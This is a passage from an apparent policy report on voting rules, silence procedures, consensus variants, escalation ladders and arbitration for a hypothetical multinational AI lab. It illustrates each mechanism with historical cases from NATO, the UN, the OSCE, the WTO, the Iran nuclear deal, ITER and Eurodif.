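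A more practical danger is that members will manipulate the waiting period. Intelsat's sixty days ran from the date someone proposed a matter for decision, not from a failed vote. Under the same rule, A could propose every contract it might want two months early, so that the lower threshold already applied when it needed the vote. B might respond with amendments and argue that each one made the proposal a new matter with a new waiting period. A charter could start the period only after a failed vote and let an independent officer decide whether an amendment restarts it.

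The length of the period matters too. Sixty days were about 5 percent of the time between Intelsat's founding and its target for global coverage. For a lab that starts a new frontier model every six months, the same proportion would be about nine days, which may be too short for B to consult its own ministries or finish a safety test. Founders could set a longer period for questions of risk and a short one for contracts. They would have good reason never to lower the threshold for releasing weights, because waiting sixty days does not make an irreversible decision safer.

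It is also uncertain whether the smaller members would accept such a rule today. In 1964 the Europeans had little to bargain with. Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, play roles in chip production that no other company can yet fill. A government with that leverage might insist on a permanent veto.

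## Silence procedures, consensus minus one and reversed consensus

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no member formally objects. A charter can use three variants of this rule to make it harder for one member to block a proposal. Under a silence procedure, members that have not objected by a deadline count as having agreed. Consensus minus one lets the others overrule a single member, usually one they accuse of a breach. Reversed consensus passes a proposal unless every member agrees to reject it.

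The table applies these rules to the example lab. As under unanimity, vote shares do not matter.

| Rule | Nobody objects | Only A objects | B and C object, A is in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, with or without a silence procedure | passes | fails | fails |
| Consensus minus one, with A accused | passes | passes | fails |
| Reversed consensus | passes | passes | passes |

### Silence at NATO

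Under a silence procedure, each government keeps its veto but must actively object to use it. NATO relies heavily on this procedure. Its founding treaty has almost no rules on decision-making, according to Michel (2024), a former Pentagon official, so the members have developed their own practice.

NATO officials first consult governments and look for compromises. If some delegates cannot state their government's position at a meeting, the secretary general or the committee's chair circulates a written draft with a deadline. The draft passes unless a government objects in writing before then, which diplomats call breaking silence. If a government breaks silence, the draft normally goes back to the committee for more negotiation, and the secretary general cannot overrule the objection. By tradition, NATO does not reveal who broke silence, although governments sometimes leak it.

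The distinction between agreeing and not objecting mattered in 1999, when NATO decided to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Polls found that 95 percent of Greeks opposed the intervention, Michel reports, but their government did not break silence. The government knew that its allies wanted to act, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) notes, and NATO's rules did not require it to vote in favour. Greece stayed out of the combat missions. It might well have blocked the campaign if it had needed to vote yes or send aircraft.

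A silence procedure does not help when a government is willing to object openly. In February 2003, shortly before the Iraq war, Türkiye asked NATO to plan its defence, and France, Germany and Belgium refused. After several days, Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, on which France did not sit, and the committee quickly approved it. The members could get around France's objection by changing the forum only because France had left that part of NATO in 1966.

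### The UN General Assembly in 2020

The UN General Assembly normally decides by consensus or by majority vote. When the pandemic closed its headquarters in March 2020, it adopted a temporary silence procedure that did not allow voting. Under the *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president was to send each draft to all members and give them at least 72 hours to object by letter. After an objection, the president could ask the sponsors or a facilitator to negotiate a new version, which went through another round.

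The silence procedure makes NATO members' existing veto slightly awkward to use, but it gave UN members a new one, since any of the 193 could block a resolution that would easily have won a majority. Even so, the UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/571* (2020) lists 37 resolutions that passed by silence between March and August, about half of them on the financing of peacekeeping missions.

The EU, Ukraine, the United States and others broke silence to block Russia's proposed declaration on the pandemic, which called for an end to sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. Russia tried again without the passage on sanctions but kept a call to end protectionist practices, the Associated Press (2020) reported. European countries and the United States blocked that version too, according to The Business Standard's *Saudi, Russian resolutions on pandemic blocked at UN General Assembly*.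 The second round did not help because the opponents still preferred no declaration.

Objectors did better with a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, because nearly everyone wanted one. In June, Britain broke silence on behalf of six countries over the phrase "shared vision for a common future". UNA-UK's *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*, from a British association that supports the UN, says the six objected because the phrase resembled a Chinese Communist Party slogan. The president offered a substitute, and the members accepted it. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reports, citing diplomats, that the United States then broke silence over a reference to the Paris climate agreement. The final text asked for action in line with "applicable State commitments" under the agreement, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows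 UN negotiations. Members agreed on the declaration in July, about two weeks late, after both objections had changed the text.

In April, a resolution on access to vaccines passed because the United States objected just after the deadline, according to diplomats quoted in an AFP report that Rappler published. The resolution was not binding, so the mistake had little effect.

Nesi (2020), in *The United Nations principal political organs and the universal pandemic*, criticises the procedure as "take it or leave it", because members could not propose amendments to a draft before it passed or failed. This makes the drafter a little like Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, although an objector could hope for a better draft in the next round. Nesi adds that when only one or a few of the 193 member states object, they carry a heavy political burden. The president of the UN General Assembly proposed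 a way to vote without meeting, but that proposal also had to pass the silence procedure. In June he informed members that someone had broken silence on it (Muhammad-Bande, 2020). The silence procedure therefore stayed in place, and the Assembly took the question up again at its next session.

### Which lab decisions could pass by silence

A silence procedure would suit frequent decisions that members can reverse, such as dividing computing time, moving small sums within a budget or approving routine safety tests. It would stop a slow ministry from holding up the lab by accident. It would not resolve the October quarrel, because B and C would object.

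The silence procedure would be dangerous for releasing model weights. If B's ministry overlooked an email or missed the deadline by an hour, as the United States apparently did in 2020, the release would go ahead and nobody could recall the weights. The charter should require each member's written consent to any such release.

The length of the deadline and who can start the procedure also matter. Seventy-two hours may be enough to read a declaration but not to evaluate a new model, and A could send out its most controversial drafts just before a holiday. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states that includes Russia and the United States, says it can use a silence procedure only if all its members first agree, which helps protect them against this. A lab's members could agree in advance on a list of suitable subjects, which would give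 them similar protection without a new negotiation each time.

### Consensus minus one and Yugoslavia

Silence procedures cannot overcome a member's objection to its own punishment. The OSCE's predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), faced this problem when Yugoslavia broke up. In Prague in January 1992, its members agreed that they could act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments.

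*The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) describes how CSCE members applied consensus minus one in stages. On 12 May they decided to act without Yugoslavia's consent until 30 June, but only on matters related to the war in Bosnia. In July, as the war continued, they excluded it from all meetings. They still expected it to observe its commitments and pay its share of the budget, 0.55 percent from 1993. The OSCE counts the suspension as the only use of the rule, but *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Simic) says that the CSCE had already used it to admit Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia over Yugoslavia's opposition.

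In a statement attached to Djoric's *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (1992), Yugoslavia's government objected to turning a forum for dialogue into one for "accusations and punishment", but acknowledged that it could not prevent the decision under the Prague rule. Critics had a stronger legal complaint about the July suspension. According to Simic, no CSCE document mentioned suspension as a possible penalty. The Prague rule allowed "appropriate action" without defining it.

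Suspension also reversed the default: Yugoslavia would now stay out unless the other states agreed to let it back, whereas before it would have kept its seat unless they agreed to act. Simic reports a view in Belgrade that any full member, including Albania and the former Yugoslav republics, could block its return. According to Perry, the OSCE wanted its monitors back in Yugoslavia before it ended the suspension, while Yugoslavia wanted the suspension lifted first. Yugoslavia returned only in November 2000, after the fall of President Slobodan Milošević.

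### Why the OSCE has not suspended Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 looked like a much clearer violation, yet Russia kept its seat. The rule lets the others ignore only one objection, so one ally, such as Belarus, is enough to protect Russia, as Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* points out. North Macedonia's foreign minister, who then chaired the OSCE, said that suspension would need the consent of 56 of the 57 members, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *OSCE chairman-in-office* (2023). Ukraine's foreign minister called for a new procedure to remove Russia, but diplomats told the Security and Human Rights Monitor that creating one would also require consensus.

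Some governments did not want Russia to leave in any case. Austria, Hungary and Kazakhstan criticised Poland's decision, as chair, to keep Russia's foreign minister out of a meeting in December 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *OSCE in Crisis Over Russian War on Ukraine*. Friesendorf and Wolff argue in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE* (2022) that the organisation would lose much of its purpose without Russia, because it offers a permanent security dialogue between Russia and the West. They also expected Russia's allies to follow it out. Yugoslavia, by contrast, was weak and had no strong allies.

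Because the other members kept Russia in the OSCE, it could go on using its veto. It had refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine in March 2022, and the organisation had no agreed budget and was running on monthly allocations. Members could still investigate human-rights violations through the Moscow Mechanism, a 1991 procedure that lets independent experts examine them without the accused state's consent. Forty-five states used it after the invasion, and the experts' report was highly critical.

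### Judging a member of the lab

A joint AI lab could use consensus minus one to respond to a breach, such as an unauthorised training run or a theft of weights. Unlike the two-thirds rule, it would let B and C together suspend A's access to shared systems. But in a lab with three members, A would need only one ally to block the suspension.

Founders might prefer to exclude the accused member and count the remaining votes as usual. With unequal votes, this can let the largest member convict another without any other member's support. If B is accused, A holds 50 of the other 70 votes, or 71 percent, which is more than the two thirds required. If A is accused, B holds 30 of the other 50, or 60 percent, and still needs C. Consensus minus one would require A to persuade C before convicting B, so it protects the smaller members better.

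The rule also needs limits on what counts as a breach. Otherwise A and C could accuse B of one whenever they wanted to remove its veto. A charter could let members use the rule only after independent inspectors had confirmed specified facts. It could also list the permitted penalties, which the CSCE failed to do. Inspectors should be able to start work without the accused member's consent, as they can under the Moscow Mechanism. An end date for each suspension would prevent one hostile neighbour from keeping a member out indefinitely.

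### Bolivia's objection at Cancún

A chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector without any written exception to consensus. The parties to the UN climate convention take most decisions by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule; some of them object to the draft rule on majorities. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries, including Bolivia, objected to the accord that the main powers had negotiated, and the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

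A year later in Cancún, Bolivia was the only country to oppose the proposed agreement. Its negotiator, Pablo Solón, argued that the agreement was far too weak to prevent dangerous warming and said repeatedly that there was no consensus. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one country could not have a veto. She recorded Bolivia's objection and declared the agreement adopted, to loud applause. The agreement included the Green Climate Fund, which channels money to developing countries.

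Bolivia had a strong legal argument. The convention does not define consensus, but diplomats usually take it to mean the absence of a formal objection. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the OSCE both use that definition, and Bolivia's objection seems clearly to have been formal. Defenders of the decision cited the lack of an agreed definition, the chair's authority to judge the mood of a meeting and the acceptance of every other government. Bolivia said it would take the matter to the International Court of Justice, but no court ever ruled on it. The other governments then carried out the agreement, which gave it political force whether or not its adoption had been lawful.

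The same method caused more disruption when the objector was more powerful. At Doha in 2012, the chair gavelled through a decision while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was trying to object. In June 2013, those three countries held up the agenda of one of the convention's main working bodies in Bonn for the whole two-week session, demanding a discussion of how the parties made decisions.

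A joint AI lab should not leave its chair this much discretion. If consensus can mean "nearly everyone", a member cannot know whether it has a veto until the chair rules, and it may reasonably suspect that the ruling depends on the member's size. Founders who want to be able to override a single objection should write that power into the charter and specify which subjects it covers.

### How the WTO reversed consensus

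Under ordinary consensus, a single objection stops a proposal, whereas reversed consensus lets it pass with the support of just one member. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses both rules in its dispute settlement system.

Before the WTO's creation in 1995, a panel of experts could rule on a trade dispute, but its report took effect only if every government accepted it. The losing government could therefore block the judgment against itself. The WTO's founders reversed the rule. If a government asks for a panel twice, the members set one up unless they all agree not to. They adopt its report on the same basis, and later authorise trade retaliation if the loser does not comply. Since the winner would have to vote against its own victory, members have never rejected a report this way. (A similar reversal brought back UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025.)

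Automatic adoption made governments more likely to be bound by a badly reasoned ruling, so the founders added a right of appeal to an Appellate Body. Its seven members served four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. But the founders kept ordinary consensus for appointments, so any government could stop the Appellate Body from working by blocking new members.

The United States began systematically blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017. It complained that the body created obligations WTO members had never accepted, missed its 90-day deadline and let its own members finish cases after their terms had expired. Two of the last three members left in December 2019, so the body could no longer hear new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020. About 130 governments have repeatedly asked to start filling the vacancies, but the United States was still refusing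 at the end of 2025, so the body remained empty.

Panels still issue rulings, but WTO rules forbid members to adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. An appeal to an empty court stays pending, so a losing government can block a ruling by "appealing into the void". Indonesia did so in December 2022, after the EU successfully challenged Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Losing governments have regained much of the veto they had before 1995, even though the rule on adopting reports is unchanged.

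In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promised to send appeals between themselves to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. WTO rules already allowed two governments to agree on arbitration, and the award binds them without a vote by the membership, so the United States could not block it. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen fries. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The arrangement works only between participants, and the United States and Indonesia had not joined by the end of 2025, so it offers no remedy against them.

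### One member as a trigger

If the example lab applied reversed consensus to training runs, A could order any run, because B and C could not stop it without A's agreement. The rule fits protective steps better. A charter could let any member trigger an outside safety test, open an investigation or pause a deployment for ten days, unless all the members rejected the request. B could then have a model tested without first convincing A and C that it was dangerous.

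This power is easy to abuse. C prefers very slow development and could demand one pause after another. The charter would need to limit how long each pause lasts and how many a member can start in a year, and require a normal vote to extend one.

The WTO's experience also suggests that founders should check every appointment an automatic rule depends on. If a lab's safety findings take effect automatically but its members must agree on the evaluators, a member that dislikes the findings can refuse to agree on replacements and let the evaluators' terms run out. Founders could appoint substitutes in advance, name an outside authority to fill vacancies or let evaluators stay until successors arrive. If they let evaluators stay, they should say so in the charter, since the United States objected when the Appellate Body relied on its own rule to let departing members finish their cases.

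### Will an overruled state comply?

A state may stop cooperating if the others overrule it on something it considers vital. Yugoslavia did so in 1993, when it ended the CSCE's monitoring missions in Kosovo and two other regions because the CSCE had suspended it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 855* (1993) called on it to reconsider, but the missions had still not returned when the OSCE held talks with it in 1998. France similarly boycotted the European Community's main meetings in 1965, when the Community was about to introduce more majority voting. The boycott lasted about seven months, until the other members accepted a political understanding that they would keep negotiating when a member's very important interests were at stake.

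The objection is strongest when a decision needs the overruled state's help to work. The CSCE's members could keep Yugoslavia out of their meetings without its consent, but they needed its permission to keep monitors in Kosovo. Similarly, B and C could cancel A's access to computers on B and C's territory, but they could not make A switch off a data centre on its own soil. A lab that expects to overrule its host should keep some of its computers, and part of any key needed to decrypt its weights, outside the host state.

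Giving A a veto would not solve this problem. If A had already started a forbidden run, its veto would only prevent the others from responding. Without a veto, B and C could at least reach a decision, though A might defy it, and a penalty they can carry out themselves may be better than nothing. The case for overruling A is weaker when the lab needs A's future cooperation more than it needs this decision, which is roughly how Friesendorf and Wolff saw Russia and the OSCE.

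Members can also overrule each other less often if they let a dissenting member opt out. Greece could tolerate the Kosovo campaign partly because it did not have to fly any missions. Similarly, C could let the lab deploy a model elsewhere if the charter allowed C to keep the model off its own territory and contribute no computing power. But opting out would not protect C from a model that escaped human control or helped someone build a weapon. A government is likely to want a real veto over decisions that carry those risks, and the founders then have to decide what the lab does while a veto is in force.

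## Escalation ladders, expert rulings, mediation and arbitration

Members that cannot outvote or overrule each other can pass the dispute to someone else. An escalation ladder sets who handles it and in what order, usually with a deadline at each level. The dispute starts with the lab's own staff, moves up through the member governments and may then go to outsiders.

| Rung | What it adds | What limits it |
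|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Facts, and options nobody had considered | Cannot commit a government |
| Directors | Control of the lab's budget and schedule | Follow their governments' instructions |
| Ministers | Power to change those instructions | May need other ministries to agree |
| Heads of government | Power to trade concessions outside the lab | Have little time or technical knowledge |
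| Mediator | Private knowledge of what each side would accept | Cannot impose a solution |
| Expert | An independent answer to a technical question | Cannot decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Tribunal | A binding interpretation of the charter | Is slow, and needs the loser to comply |

In the October dispute, the lab's engineers might find that the safety tests need only a fifth of the data centre, which would leave room for a training run. But if B and C object to the run because they fear the larger model, the engineers cannot settle the dispute. Ministers could change the directors' instructions, and A's head of government could offer B something unrelated to AI, such as a defence contract.

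A mediator is useful when both sides would accept the same compromise but neither wants to suggest it. A might tell a mediator that it could wait two months, but it would not tell B, because B might then ask for four. Mediation can also work after a binding ruling has failed. In 1977 an arbitral tribunal awarded three islands in the Beagle Channel to Chile, but Argentina declared the award void, and the two countries came close to war the next year. Pope John Paul II then mediated, and in 1984 the two countries signed a treaty that gave Chile the islands and Argentina most of the rights in the surrounding sea.

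An escalation ladder can also delay a compromise, because directors who expect ministers to take over have a reason to save their concessions for the ministers' talks. Deadlines help only if missing the last one has a consequence.

### The Iran deal's 65 days

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and reproduced its dispute procedure, which sets a time limit for every step.

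| Who considers the complaint | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A Joint Commission of the participants | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, an Advisory Board, or both at once | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission again, if the board has given an opinion | 5 days |
| The Security Council | 30 days |

The Joint Commission had to meet within a week of a request, or three days if the matter was urgent, according to *Joint Commission*, a document from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Each side in the dispute chose one member of the three-member Advisory Board, and the third was independent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the board was expected to investigate technical matters. Its opinion was not binding.

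A state that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back automatically, which diplomats call snapback.

China and Russia can normally veto UN sanctions, but under this procedure a veto could only defeat the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Once a participant had made a complaint, any of the five permanent members, including Britain, France and the United States, could use its veto to guarantee the default outcome, which was the return of the sanctions, and no single power could block it.

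The earlier steps were easier to delay, because the participants could extend the first two by consensus. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 14 January 2020. The participants extended the discussion nine days later and again, indefinitely, on 4 February, according to Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes. The dispute did not reach the Security Council that time.

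### The sanctions return

On 28 August 2025 the three European governments notified the Security Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of the deal. One of their main grounds, according to *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the research organisation Security Council Report, was that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. They could not wait much longer, because their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October.

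The Europeans offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA on inspections, but it contained no deadlines. The Europeans could have stopped the 30-day clock by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the issue, but did not.

In the Council's vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued relief from sanctions, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month extension of the deal, and every member voted as it had before, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive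 Plan of Action*. Both proposals fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so nobody had to use a veto. Under the existing resolution, the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Iran, China and Russia rejected this. On the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, their UN representatives argued in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. They concluded that the resolution had expired and the sanctions had not returned.

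The drafting left some room for this argument. The deal expected a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps, but the paragraph of the resolution that starts the 30-day clock mentions only a notification from a participant that believes another has seriously failed to comply. Britain told the Council that this notification was enough. A joint AI lab's charter should state whether a member must exhaust the earlier steps before giving notice, because a member that expects to lose will look for a missed step.

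Both interpretations persisted the following summer, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). China and Russia could not stop the default from formally taking effect, but they could obstruct the committee meant to oversee the sanctions. In March 2026, two weeks into an American war on Iran, they tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee and lost the vote 11 to 2, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). In September the committee still had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

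The procedure had some effect, since the EU restored its own sanctions within days. But a default that no member can veto may still need the cooperation of the states that oppose it, as the CSCE's monitoring missions in Yugoslavia did. A joint lab's charter could impose a freeze after 65 days, but the freeze would have the same weakness if A controlled the data centre.

### How ITER's members chose a site

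ITER's founding members ended a long deadlock over where to build the reactor by striking a bargain, without a ruling from an outsider. By late 2003 the choice was between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia supported the EU's proposal of Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Japan's proposal of Rokkasho, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). India had not yet joined, so the members were split three to three.

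Technical arguments did not help much. The members discussed earthquakes and the distance from Cadarache to the nearest industrial harbour, about 100 km, but their ministers had already described both sites as excellent. According to ITER's own history, even a four-to-two majority would have been undesirable, because the project needed unanimity. In November 2004 the European Commission pressured the others by suggesting that Europe could build the reactor with China and Russia alone.

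Meanwhile, Japan and the EU negotiated over what the loser would get. By 5 May 2005 they had agreed on the roles of a "host" and a "non-host" without naming either. *Joint Paper* (Ministerial Meeting for ITER, 2005) sets out the terms.

| | Host | Non-host |
|---|---|---|
| Share of construction costs | 50% | 10% |
| Share of components supplied | 40% | 20% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% |
| Payment towards extra fusion research in the non-host's territory | €339 million | €339 million |

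The host would also support the non-host's candidate for director-general and its bid to host a later demonstration reactor. Agreeing on the terms first gave each side a reason to make both roles acceptable, since it might end up with either. This incentive was probably weak by May, because France was already predicting victory. A Japanese official insisted the next day that nobody had chosen a site, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*.

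All six members agreed on Cadarache at a meeting in Moscow on 28 June, 18 months after their ministers had first failed to choose. The side payments made it easier for Japan to concede, but the head of ITER's international team told Physics Today that Japan had also feared that more delay would damage the project. The European threat to go ahead without Japan may have mattered too.

A joint AI lab could use the same method if B and C both wanted the next data centre. It would be less useful in a dispute over safety, because if B thinks a training run could cause a disaster, giving B a larger share of the staff would not make the run safer.

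### Expert determination and the AGI panel

In expert determination, the parties agree in advance to accept a specialist's answer to a technical question, such as whether a model exceeded a specified score on a dangerous-capabilities test. The method is much less suited to deciding whether a model is safe enough, because two member states might both accept an expert's estimate that a run has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident and still disagree about whether to take that chance.

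Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have a panel of experts rule on a difficult question with a lot of money at stake. Under terms announced in October, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified the claim, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. A positive finding would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

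Willison (2026) traces the complicated history of the companies' definition of AGI in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In 2024, The Information reported that an agreement between the companies instead used the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant might be more useful than an AI researcher for applying that definition, but would still have to forecast profits that a system had not yet earned.

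The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement did not mention the panel, but Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Neither company had announced a finding by the panel.

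The companies replaced a technical finding with a date, which is much harder to dispute. They were also renegotiating their cloud and licensing arrangements, so the change doesn't prove that expert determination cannot work for AI. A joint AI lab could reduce the problem by agreeing on the tests and naming the experts before anyone knows whom the results will favour. It should also let any member refer a question to the experts. Under the published terms of October 2025, the panel's job was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it had nothing to decide until OpenAI made one.

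### When a tribunal's decision is binding

A tribunal normally has power over states only if they have consented to it. They can consent in the founding treaty, before any dispute exists, or wait until one arises. Four international technical projects handle this in different ways.

| Project | First steps | If those fail | Fresh consent needed for a binding ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Talks between space agencies, then governments | Any method the partners agree on | Yes |
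| ITER | Talks, then mediation if one side requests it | Any method the members agree on | Yes |
| CERN | Help from the governing council | International Court of Justice, unless the states choose another method | No |
| European Space Agency | Settlement through the governing council | Arbitration if one side requests it | No |

At ITER, one side in a dispute can request mediation without the other's agreement. The chair of ITER's council, or a neutral substitute, must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish the mediation within another 60. The mediator then reports with recommendations, which neither side has to follow.

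The CERN and European Space Agency clauses produce binding decisions, but only on the interpretation or application of their conventions. A similar clause would let a tribunal decide whether the example lab's members had already authorised the October run, but not whether the run was a good idea. If the charter clearly requires a two-thirds vote and A has only 50 percent, the tribunal can only confirm that the vote failed.

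The two organisations with binding clauses began as European projects, while the space station and ITER include both the United States and Russia. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but founders should not assume that large military powers will accept CERN's clause for frontier AI.

### Eurodif and the missing agreement

Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment company in France, resembles a joint AI lab in that several countries paid for the plant but only the host had access to the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that Iran lent $1 billion for the plant's construction in 1974, in return for the right to buy 10 percent of its enriched uranium. Iran held its interest through a 40 percent stake in Sofidif, a French company that owned a quarter of Eurodif.

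After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled the agreements, and the French companies began arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The parties signed the arbitrators' terms of reference in January 1981. In April 1985 the arbitrators decided that the Iranian side owed Sofidif compensation, but had not yet calculated the amount.

The Paris Court of Appeal (1986) annulled the award, leaving the parties without a valid one after almost six years. Different combinations of companies had signed the contracts, and no single arbitration agreement covered them all. One contract placed arbitration in Paris, others in Geneva, and another named no city. The arbitrators had treated two of the contracts as parts of a whole and moved on to the merits before settling which disputes they had the power to hear.

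The loan needed its own arbitration agreement, which Iran's parliament ratified in May 1987 after France had agreed to repay $330 million, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*. French companies also tried to seize loan repayments due to Iran, and that dispute reached France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, in 1989 (*Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*).

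The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran recovered $1.6 billion, including interest, and the French firms received compensation. By then Iran also wanted the enriched uranium, but France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any. Iran has since used the episode to argue that it needs its own enrichment plants.

A revolution and years of hostility between the two governments made this case unusually bitter, but the drafting error is easy to repeat. A joint AI lab will probably have separate contracts for its chips, data centres, loans and model licences. If their arbitration clauses differ, a member can spend years disputing which tribunal should hear the case. The founders should put one arbitration clause in the charter and require every related contract to use it. They should also decide whether a member keeps access to the models during a dispute, since money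 paid twelve years later would not adequately replace that access.

### Two years of law and six doublings

Arbitration between states often takes two to five years, but it can be quicker if the parties agree on a strict timetable. The table compares the length of some well-known cases with two possible rates of AI progress.

| Case | Approximate duration | Doublings, at one every 4 months | Doublings, at one every 7 months |
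|---|---|---|---|
| Abyei: Sudan and a southern Sudanese movement, 2008–09 | 12 months | 3 | 1.7 |
| Iron Rhine railway: Belgium and the Netherlands, 2003–05 | 22 months | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| South China Sea: Philippines and China, 2013–16 | 42 months | 10.5 | 6 |
| Bay of Bengal: Bangladesh and India, 2009–14 | 57 months | 14 | 8 |

The doublings refer to the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year case, so by the end models could complete tasks 64 times as long as at the start.

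That figure is very uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months for a stricter version of the measure. Over two years, these doubling times imply anything from an 11-fold to a nearly 300-fold increase. METR also said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is continuing. Longer tasks also do not translate directly into greater usefulness or danger.

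Even on the slowest of these estimates, the lab would have moved on to other models before a two-year case ended, so the ruling would come too late to settle the October quarrel. Arbitration is better suited to questions that will still matter by then, such as who owns the weights or how much a departing member should receive.

### Temporary orders and emergency arbitrators

In urgent cases, courts and tribunals can order interim measures, which protect the parties' rights until the final decision. In October 2013 the Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized. The tribunal issued the order about a month later, while the arbitrators hearing the main case took until 2015 to rule that Russia had acted unlawfully.

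Interim measures can also protect property that would be hard to recover. In September 2025 a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre ruled against Niger's sale of uranium from a disputed mine, according to *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger* (2025), an announcement by Orano, the French nuclear company that brought the case. An order against releasing model weights would have a similar purpose, and the case for it would be stronger because a government might be able to buy back uranium but not released weights.

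A fast ruling does not ensure compliance. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, and Russia ignored the order. A state can also refuse to take part, as India has in the Indus waters arbitration with Pakistan.

Appointing a full tribunal can take months, so some arbitration institutions provide an emergency arbitrator who can act first. Companies already take shareholder disputes to such institutions, such as those over TNK-BP and Danone's Chinese venture. An ICC emergency arbitrator has 15 days after receiving the file to make an order, and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce allows five. But the ICC's current rules exclude arbitration agreements that arise from a treaty from this emergency procedure. States that found a lab by treaty would need to write their own procedure and should probably appoint the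 emergency arbitrator in advance.

An emergency arbitrator could keep the weights secret while the members argued about releasing them. The October run is a harder case, because A would lose months it could not recover if the arbitrator blocked the run, and B and C might face the danger they wanted to prevent if the arbitrator allowed it. An order to "preserve the status quo" would only reopen the argument over what the members had already authorised.

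Like pauses that a single member can trigger, emergency orders need time limits. A freeze that lasted until the end of a two-year case would give C most of what it wanted, even if it lost. The charter could limit an emergency order to 30 days, require a full tribunal to renew it, and set a deadline for the final decision.

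## Two-member bodies with equal representation

If C left the example lab and A and B each held 50 percent of the votes, most of the voting rules described so far would stop working. Any threshold above half would need both members, so a simple majority would be the same as unanimity and every vote would be a veto. Consensus minus one would let either member punish the other on its own word. A casting vote would give the chair's government control of everything, so a neutral tie-breaker has to come from outside. (Companies owned half and half have the same problem.)

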